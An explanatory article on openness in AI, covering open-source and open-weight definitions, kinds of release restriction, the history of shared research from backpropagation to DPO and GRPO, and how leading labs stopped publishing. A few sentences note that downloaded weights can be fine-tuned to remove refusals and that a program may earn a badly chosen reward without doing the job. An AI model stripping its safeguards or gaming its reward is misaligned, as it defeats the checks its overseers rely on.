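# Open research, open models and AI safety: what openness built and what restricting it would cost

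## What openness means in AI and what can be restricted

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which a developer lets other people obtain, use, study, change and share the parts of an AI system. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces the idea to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that anyone should be free to run, study and modify a program, and to share copies of the original or a modified version. These freedoms require access to the source code, the instructions that a programmer writes. In the late 1990s, developers around projects such as the Netscape browser and the Linux operating system coined the name "open source" for these ideals.

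The name fits AI less well, because a computer derives a modern AI model from data rather than a person writing it line by line. The parts that a developer might share therefore differ from source code. Researchers use openly released models to study how AI systems fail and how to make them safer, but people with worse intentions can download the same models and remove the protections against misuse. Since 2023 governments have debated whether to limit such releases.

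### What a model consists of

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, which take in text, and often images and sound, and produce text. Building one requires an architecture, training data, training code and a great deal of computing. The architecture specifies which mathematical operations the network applies to an input, and in what order. The data are mostly text, which developers count in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The training code runs the data through the network and gradually adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The weights start out arbitrary and end up holding what the model has learned. Running the finished model requires the weights, the architecture and a short program called inference code, but not the data or the training code.

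Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, shows the proportions. Its smaller version has 8 billion weights. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, the team trained its predecessor on 15 trillion tokens and then continued with about 4 trillion more, which comes to over 2,000 tokens for every weight. The result is small by comparison. Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, gives the rule: multiply the number of weights by the bits that each one takes up and divide by eight to get bytes. At the common setting of 16 bits, or two bytes:

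8,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 16,000,000,000 bytes, or 16 gigabytes.

A file that size fits on a memory stick, and a connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer it in a little over 20 minutes. Running the model takes some additional working memory. Copying the file costs next to nothing, and each copy works as well as the original.

Once people have downloaded an open model, no one can recall the copies. Websites that host models can delete a file, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still get the file from someone who saved it. The Apertus team asks people to accept a use policy before they download its model, which also gives the team a way to send them updates, but nobody has to install an update,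 and the licence lets people pass the model on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, while an open release can't be reversed.

### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish some of these parts and keep the others. The least it can publish is a paper describing a method, which a competent team with enough money and computers can use to build something similar. Code saves that team work and supplies details that papers leave out. A public dataset lets others train on the same material and search it for private information or for questions later used to test the model. If the developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without training one themselves.

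Besides the final weights, developers can also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers can use these to find out when a behaviour first appeared. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) released checkpoints from every major stage, together with the settings, data mixtures and code. A full training record also includes the order in which the model was trained on its data. *SwaFlow* (2026) released 386 complete training states for a family of experimental language models, along with the data order, so that another group can restart training from any of them, change one thing and observe the effect.

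These degrees of openness can't be strictly ranked, because developers release different parts of their models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) published the recipes and test results for 48 training runs but had no clearance to release the weights, so anyone who wants those models must train them again. Commercial developers of "open" models usually release the weights without the recipe. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats open versus closed as a false dichotomy, because the benefits and risks depend on which parts a developer makes public.

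### Open-source and open-weight models

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Under it, a system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to provide, on terms that the OSI approves:

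- the parameters, meaning the weights and other learned settings;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative requires developers to release only the training data they are free to share, although accounts of its definition, including Young's, often list the training data themselves as a requirement. Its reasons are mainly legal, and it explains them in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. A hospital may train a model on patient records that it cannot publish. Laws that permit training on copyrighted text often forbid passing the text on, and a work in the public domain in one country may not be in another. For data it cannot share, a developer must say where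 outsiders can obtain or buy them or, if they can't, describe the data closely enough that, for example, another hospital could assemble a matching set from its own patients.

Critics attack this compromise from both sides. Some want all the data, because without them nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The OSI answers that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Others think the definition already asks too much, since people who modify a model start from its weights and would never pay to retrain it. The OSI accepts that practitioners do not necessarily need the data to modify a model, but it insists on the training code. How much needs to be open depends largely on the purpose, since weights are enough to change what a model does, but finding out where a behaviour came from often takes the data too.

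When volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the institute Ai2, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok failed, because parts were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive. (The OSI does not regard these results as certificates.)

Most models that companies advertise as open would fail in the same way. They are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights, even if the developer withholds everything else. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 releases against 24 items of information about the main phase of training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 items on average, and the 14 that also came with substantial code and data met 16.07. Part of that gap follows from the grouping,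 since the availability of code and data determined which group a release belonged to. The results within the open-weight group are more informative. Developers stated the size of the dataset in 23 of the 27 cases but adequately explained how they had acquired the data in only five, and none released the training code or enough information to replicate the data. Their reasons for withholding information include trade secrets and the limits on resharing data.

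Licences can narrow openness further. Under the terms for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, anyone who uses the model to improve another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 adopted a non-binding vocabulary for different degrees of openness. "Weights Available" covers models whose licence restricts their use, and "Open Weights" covers those under a true open-source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and the data, except for data that is legally or technically impossible to share. A fourth label is for models with fully open data, without exceptions. Bengio and colleagues use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model with publicly downloadable weights. The looser sense is more useful for questions of misuse, because a licence does little to stop a person who already intends to break the law.

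### Using a model and holding its weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights but can still let others use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable to fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets an outside program send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and receive its outputs. The developer can log and refuse requests, suspend customers and replace the model overnight. Some APIs also let customers train the model further, within limits the developer sets.

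Supervised access allows more than ordinary use, but the developer still grants it and sets its limits. For example, an outside auditor might examine a model before release, or a research programme might receive a version without its usual filters. Supervised access and the plain API are both forms of what the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes structured access as controlled interfaces through which a developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

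Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without an internet connection, inspect any number inside it, alter it and give it away, all without anyone's continuing consent. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted more than 250 publications that relied on open weights by kind of use. Of the eight kinds in their scheme, five were possible only with the weights and two mostly required them. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the answers, did not require the weights. It was almost the only thing researchers did in a comparison set of more than 130 papers on closed models.

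*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. It can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so researchers must be able to read those computations as the model runs.

*Safeguards* are measures against harmful use. Developers train some into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, and place others around it, such as filters and account monitoring. People who download the weights get only the safeguards trained into the model, and *tamper resistance* is how well those survive when someone changes the weights. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Because an API provides those outputs, a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities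 even if its developer keeps the weights private.

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability of its time. The *marginal risk* of releasing a model is the harm the release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues point out that judging releases by marginal risk alone can miss a large total increase in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, and many small, acceptable increases can add up.

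### Five kinds of restriction

People who argue about "restricting" open AI may have any of five measures in mind.

| Measure | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a paper | The researchers or their employer | Outsiders do not learn the method, at least until someone rediscovers it |
| Not releasing weights | The developer | Outsiders may still use the model through an API and read about it |
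| Required testing or approval before release | A government | The developer may publish the weights only after meeting set conditions |
| Export control | A government | Nobody may transfer the model to certain countries or people without a licence |
| A ban on using foreign models | A government | People at home lose the lawful use of files that remain available elsewhere |

An argument for one kind of restriction can fail completely for another. Nobody can recall released weights, which is a good reason for a developer to hesitate before releasing them and for a government to want tests first. But it doesn't support banning a foreign model that is already public, because a ban wouldn't recall the weights either. Such a ban needs other grounds, for example that the model might contain hidden security flaws or leave a country's companies dependent on a foreign supplier.

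An objection to one kind of restriction may not apply to another. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* opposed the limits on Chinese open-weight models that the United States was considering in July 2026. It argued that the models would stay available to everyone else while American security researchers lost the chance to examine them. This is a strong argument against a ban on use, but it doesn't apply to a model that its developer has never released, since there are no copies abroad for anyone to examine.

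Export controls affect closed and open models differently. A company that sells a closed model can check who its customers are and turn some of them away. Weights posted for public download are available in every country, so a rule against supplying them to a few countries would in practice ban open release altogether, unless it exempted published files. Required testing still allows the open release of models that pass. How much it restricts openness depends on how many models fail, how long the tests take and whether a university or a small company can afford them.

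The OSI's article also argues that today's AI systems, including closed ones, exist because researchers shared their work. Its examples are the published design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and the open-source software that developers use to train and run them. These examples are papers and code, which a laboratory can continue to share while keeping its weights private. The history is therefore most directly an argument against withholding papers, and it is an argument against withholding weights only to the extent that released models also helped build the field.

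## How openly shared research built modern AI

The Open Source Initiative and Nvidia both argued from history in the same week of July 2026. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other organisations also signed the letter.

People who cite this history can be making different claims. The most modest is that open work contributed greatly to modern AI. A stronger claim is that modern AI could not have arisen without it. The most important question for policy is whether the history justifies releasing the weights of today's strongest models. Much of the evidence is in the original papers, where researchers recorded whose work they had used and what they released themselves.

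### Backpropagation and a shared test

Training a neural network requires working out, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the output better or worse. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, most AI researchers had rejected neural networks by the early 1970s because nobody had a good way to do this for networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short letter to *Nature*, set out backpropagation, the method that revived neural networks.

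The method has two passes. In the forward pass, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function to the total and sends the result to the next layer. The computer then calculates the error, which is half the squared difference between the actual and desired output, summed over all outputs and examples. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates how fast the error changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

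Suppose a single weight is 3, the input is 2 and the desired output is 5, and leave out the curve. The output is 3 × 2 = 6, so the error is ½ × (6 − 5)² = 0.5. At this point the error rises at a rate of 1 per unit of output, and the output rises by 2 per unit of weight, so the error rises at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to 2.8, which lowers the output to 5.6 and the error to 0.18. In a deep network, a single backward pass multiplies rates in this way from layer to layer and gives the rate for every weight. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a small network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, such as who was whose aunt, and it got the other four right.

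Backpropagation was older than the 1986 paper. Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants independently, and LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, traced the basic principle to control theory in the early 1960s. For some twenty years hardly anyone realised that it could train a learning machine. LeCun and colleagues credit the 1986 paper with popularising a simple and efficient procedure, which it could do only because it was published.

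LeCun was by then at AT&T, the telephone company, where he developed *convolutional* networks for reading handwriting. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a pen stroke wherever it falls and has far fewer weights to learn. The AT&T team needed a common test to compare it fairly with other methods. The US standards institute, NIST, had collected tidy handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees for training and messy ones from high-school students for testing. Results therefore depended on whose handwriting was in each set. The team mixed the two sets and called the result MNIST, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

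On the same test, a simple linear method got 12% of digits wrong, matching each digit to its nearest neighbours in the training set got 5% wrong, and the convolutional network LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong. Some other methods had similar error rates, including a version of the support vector machine that reached 0.8% but needed much more computation. AT&T's researchers put the dataset online, and LeCun and Cortes, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, recommended it to people who wanted to try their methods on real data without spending much effort on preparing it. Deng (2012) compared its role with that of TIMIT, a set of recordings on which speech researchers had tested their algorithms. A system built around the network was reading millions of bank cheques when the paper appeared, so the company was selling a product while its researchers published the design and the test data.

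### ImageNet and AlexNet

MNIST was too small and easy to show whether neural networks could recognise ordinary photographs. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, later a professor at Stanford, began to assemble a dataset that would cover every noun in English. Her team collected images from the web and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them, and ImageNet grew to over 14 million pictures. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), anyone could download the labelled training images, but after the first year the organisers withheld the test labels and scored the entries on their own server. A program could offer five labels for each picture and was marked wrong only if none of them was correct.

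| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs with two US universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |

The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition had an error of 26.2%, almost ten points behind the Toronto team. The Toronto team also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, which reached 15.3%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with 60 million weights, which Alex Krizhevsky had trained on two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. The work combined backpropagation, LeCun's convolutional design, a public dataset and a chip that Nvidia had developed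 for 3D graphics.

Other groups copied AlexNet at once. Twenty-four teams entered the contest in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error on the same task at about 5%, which ResNet beat in 2015. *Academic competitions* (2023) calls the contest a catalyst and test bed for these advances rather than their cause. That seems right, but a shared test made AlexNet's lead hard to dismiss. A Swiss laboratory's network, DanNet, had already won four image recognition contests in 2011, and Hsu attributes its smaller influence to the smaller datasets in those contests.

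Krizhevsky put cuda-convnet, his code for running convolutional networks on graphics cards, online for others to use. But the complete 2012 AlexNet program became Google's property when Google bought the three AlexNet researchers' company, and the Computer History Museum published it only in March 2025, after five years of talks. By then programmers had rebuilt AlexNet many times from the paper, because a good description and some of the code were enough for the method to spread.

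### Software that computes the gradients

Working out a backward pass by hand is slow, and mistakes can be hard to notice. *Automatic differentiation* software does it instead. Any network is a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, each with a known derivative. The software records which operations produced the output, then goes through them in reverse and multiplies their derivatives together, as in the example with one weight. Researchers write only the forward calculation, so they can try a new design in an afternoon.

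Several free programs brought this into common use. Torch, which researchers in Switzerland released in 2002, offered ready-made network layers that users could combine, each with its own backward step. Theano, from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, went further around 2010 by deriving the gradient of a mathematical expression the user wrote and translating both into fast code for graphics cards. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, applied a similar approach across many machines, but its early versions required users to lay out the whole calculation before running any of it. Facebook's PyTorch, released in 2017, records operations as they happen, so users can write ordinary loops and conditions and inspect any intermediate number. It became the most widely used framework in AI research.

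The Open Source Initiative cites research that values open-source software at $8.8 trillion and finds that companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software without it. The $8.8 trillion figure, from a 2024 Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, is the estimated cost if every firm that uses a program had to rebuild it for itself. They estimate that writing each program again only once would cost about $4 billion. Both figures cover widely used open-source software in general, so neither measures the value of AI frameworks, let alone released weights.

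Papers also began to circulate faster through arXiv, a free server that physicists started in 1991, where researchers can post papers without waiting months for journal or conference review. AI researchers came to rely on it, and 22 of the 40 references in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer are to preprints. One of these preprints, from May 2017, describes a competing translation system from Facebook. The transformer paper appeared in June and compared its results with Facebook's. If Facebook had waited for review before sharing its paper, the Google team behind the transformer would probably not have seen Facebook's method until after finishing its own.

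### From attention to the GPT models

In 2014 a typical neural translation system consisted of two *recurrent* networks, which process text one word at a time. An encoder read the sentence and compressed it into a fixed number of values, and a decoder wrote the translation from those. This worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed size was the bottleneck. The model they built in Montreal keeps a separate list of numbers, or vector, for every word in the source sentence. Before it writes each new word, it takes a weighted average of those vectors:

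c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors for the n source words, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. A small network first scores how relevant each source word is to the next word of the translation. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 0, 1 and 2, for example, become weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. This way of weighting the source words is called *attention*. In one test sentence, the model translated "European Economic Area" into French and correctly matched the first French word, "zone", to the last English word, "Area".

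With the same training data, attention raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. An older phrase-based system still scored 33.30, and the new system matched it only on sentences without rare words. The data came from a public translation contest, and the researchers released their code, which ran on Theano.

Recurrence remained a problem. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network must finish with the second word before it can start on the third, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time waiting. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, working at Google, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. Every word now attends to the other words directly, and the computer can process all the positions in a training sentence together. They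 called the design the *transformer*. Its central formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row for each position in the text, and the model computes them from the words' vectors using weights learned in training. For each position, the model compares that position's row of Q (the query) with every row of K (the keys) by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A large sum means the other position is relevant. Softmax converts the sums into weights, and the result is the weighted average of the rows of V (the values), as in the Montreal model. Dividing the sums by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query, keeps them from growing so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position and training stalls. In the original model d was 64, so the divisor was 8. Each layer ran eight such calculations in parallel,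 and each could learn a different kind of relation between words.

The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, but for sentences the trade-off was well worth it. The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier combination of models, after three and a half days of training on one machine with eight graphics chips.

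Besides the Montreal group's work, the Google team used shortcut connections between layers from Microsoft Research, two techniques from Toronto for stabilising and regularising training, and a method from Edinburgh for splitting rare words into pieces. The team trained its model on data from the same public contest and published its code, which was built with TensorFlow.

OpenAI's first GPT model followed in June 2018. The company took the half of the transformer that writes text, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones, and trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books that academic researchers had gathered. With a little further training, the same model could answer questions or classify sentences. GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept the basic design but were much larger. OpenAI at first held back the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. By OpenAI's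 figures, its training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, more than 13,000 times the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ used for the larger transformer of 2017, three years earlier. The idea behind GPT-3 was public, but few organisations could afford to train a model that large.

### From human preferences to DeepSeek

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably follow instructions. The method that addressed this came from AI safety research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, started from a problem with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It is hard to write down a reward that captures what people want from a task such as cleaning a table, and a program may earn a badly chosen reward without doing the job properly.

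Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each clip a score that accounts for these choices. If the scores of clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

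If two behaviours have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73%. The formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper. Reinforcement learning then trains the program to earn high scores from the reward model, which can rate far more behaviour than any person could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper states that its basic approach follows earlier work by Riad Akrour and others. Its own contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks. The researchers, too, used TensorFlow.

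*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017, to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, relied on much the same procedure.

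The procedure was expensive and awkward to run, since it needed a separate reward model and a delicate round of reinforcement learning. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that both could be dropped. They began with the goal that OpenAI's last step pursues, which is to earn a high reward r without drifting too far from the starting model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives an answer y. Mathematically, the best possible new model then gives that answer the probability

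p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where β sets how strongly the training penalises drift, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the model itself:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, and Z cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, without a reward model. The Stanford team tested this on GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, whose weights were all public. It could not have run these experiments through an ordinary API, because the method changes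 the weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek simplified a different part. PPO normally trains an additional network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Zhihong Shao and colleagues replaced it with a comparison inside a group. Their method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer the advantage

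advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. GRPO scores each answer in a group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely. GRPO descended from methods that relied on human preferences, but for much of R1's training the reward came instead from checking whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests.

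A technique from a safety paper at two Western laboratories reached a leading Chinese model in less than eight years, and the people who improved it at each stage worked from published descriptions. This helped safety by giving developers everywhere a practical way to train models to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The technique also made language models much more useful and valuable, so publishing safety research sped up the commercial race.

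### What open sharing did not supply

Histories that focus on papers can overlook the commercial technology that the research relied on. Krizhevsky's bedroom computer depended on Nvidia's graphics chips and on CUDA, the company's system for programming them, which is free to use but not open source. Hsu says deep networks, large datasets and graphics chips each needed the others, and Nvidia developed its chips as a commercial product protected by patents and trade secrets.

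Private data mattered too. OpenAI drew most of the prompts for InstructGPT from customers who had tried earlier versions through its API. To test whether public data would have done as well, it fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared these models and InstructGPT with a baseline trained only on the contractors' written answers. People preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN and T0 models to it only 30% and 27% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that public datasets did not reflect how people used language models. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT because the test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, but those customers were the people it was meant to serve.

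Companies also did a growing share of the research. The transformer paper's eight authors all did the work at Google, though one was listed under the University of Toronto. In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. University researchers were still publishing, but they could no longer build the biggest systems.

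AT&T, Google, Microsoft and Facebook paid for much of this openly published research, and they had business reasons to let their researchers publish. Scientists wanted credit for their work, and a company that gave away its framework could later hire people who already knew how to use it. But a company could stop sharing once secrecy became more profitable.

### How far the argument from history goes

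The evidence that open work contributed greatly to modern AI is about as strong as historical evidence can be. GPT-3's design builds on research at Google, which built on earlier research in Montreal, and the researchers credited earlier work at every step. Public datasets let researchers compare results, and free software let new groups start where earlier ones had finished. Closed models also build on this work, as the Open Source Initiative points out.

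Probably nobody can settle whether modern AI could have arisen without openly shared research. Some evidence suggests that no single publication was indispensable. Several people found backpropagation independently, DanNet came before AlexNet, and Vaswani and colleagues list three existing designs that were also meant to reduce the need to process text one word at a time. But most of these rival researchers were reading one another's papers, so their near-simultaneous discoveries don't show what isolated laboratories would have managed. A secretive field would most likely have got there later and with more duplicated effort, but we can't tell from the history how much later.

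This record offers the least support for releasing the weights of today's strongest models. Before 2018, researchers mostly shared ideas, code and data, although many groups also downloaded and adapted image networks from Oxford, and language researchers did the same with lists of word vectors. Released weights became more important afterwards and made possible work such as the DPO experiments. But the Stanford team used models far weaker than the best of 2023, so its success supports having capable open models to study, and much less clearly supports opening the most capable ones.

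The absence of disasters in those years is also weak evidence. A program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories or a translation model from 2017 could do little harm in anyone's hands. Open models are also harder to fix than open-source software, to which Nvidia compares them. A developer who learns of a flaw in an open-source program can usually read the faulty lines, correct them and send out an update, but nobody can yet find a dangerous ability in a model's weights and delete it with the same confidence. Nvidia and its co-signatories concede that open weights carry risks but argue that the benefits for competition and defence outweigh them. They may be right, but their claim is about present models and attackers, and the history of backpropagation or the transformer can't settle it.

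## How the leading laboratories closed their work and who kept releasing models

In 2018 OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model along with the paper. By March 2023 it was withholding both the weights of its best model and almost everything about how it had built the model. The two changes came about three years apart. Several companies keep their weights private but still publish a good deal of research.

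### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It first held work back for these reasons in February 2019, with GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, and withheld the training code and the text of the 8 million web pages it had trained the model on. It feared that people would use the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and had four outside institutions study the model.

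Irene Solaiman and colleagues set out the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found articles written by GPT-2, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. But a team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's detector recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, which is too unreliable to use alone.

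The delay did not stop others from replicating GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and that month two Brown University graduates published their own version with 1.5 billion weights, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported a lack of misuse, but this is hard to interpret because the largest version had only just come out.

In 2020, OpenAI still published a long paper on GPT-3's design, data sources and computing, but it never released the weights. Outsiders could use the model only through an API, and at first they had to apply for access. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for its research and that the model was too big for most people to run. It also wanted to be able to cut off harmful uses it had not foreseen.

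In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also published its research but kept the resulting model, Chinchilla, private. It had trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data, and concluded that developers should use about 20 tokens of training data for every weight. Meta's researchers used this finding for their own models, which shows that a laboratory can help its competitors a great deal without releasing any weights.

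OpenAI stopped publishing the technical details of its models with GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023, about 100 pages long, gave test scores and described the safety testing, but left out the model's size and architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason for the time being and that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful for that.

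### Research findings that companies hold back

Google, whose researchers had published the transformer, became more guarded around the same time. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff in February to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* described further restrictions at Google DeepMind, which now combined Google's two main AI laboratories. Current and former researchers told them that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. According to one employee, DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that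 it blocked papers on security flaws.

Publication counts fit these accounts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found some evidence of a general decline in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. Competition may not be the only cause, because DeepMind was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, Google's commercial model.

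Companies still publish a lot of safety research. Of the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their work in this area than any of the six universities. All three companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can read about many of these experiments but can't repeat them on the same models.

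Strauss and colleagues worry that the companies with the most data on how their products cause harm have the least reason to publish it. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, though both figures come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. Because both shares are low, they are better evidence that researchers in general neglect these subjects than that companies suppress results.

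In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed many of the questions and some of the companies.

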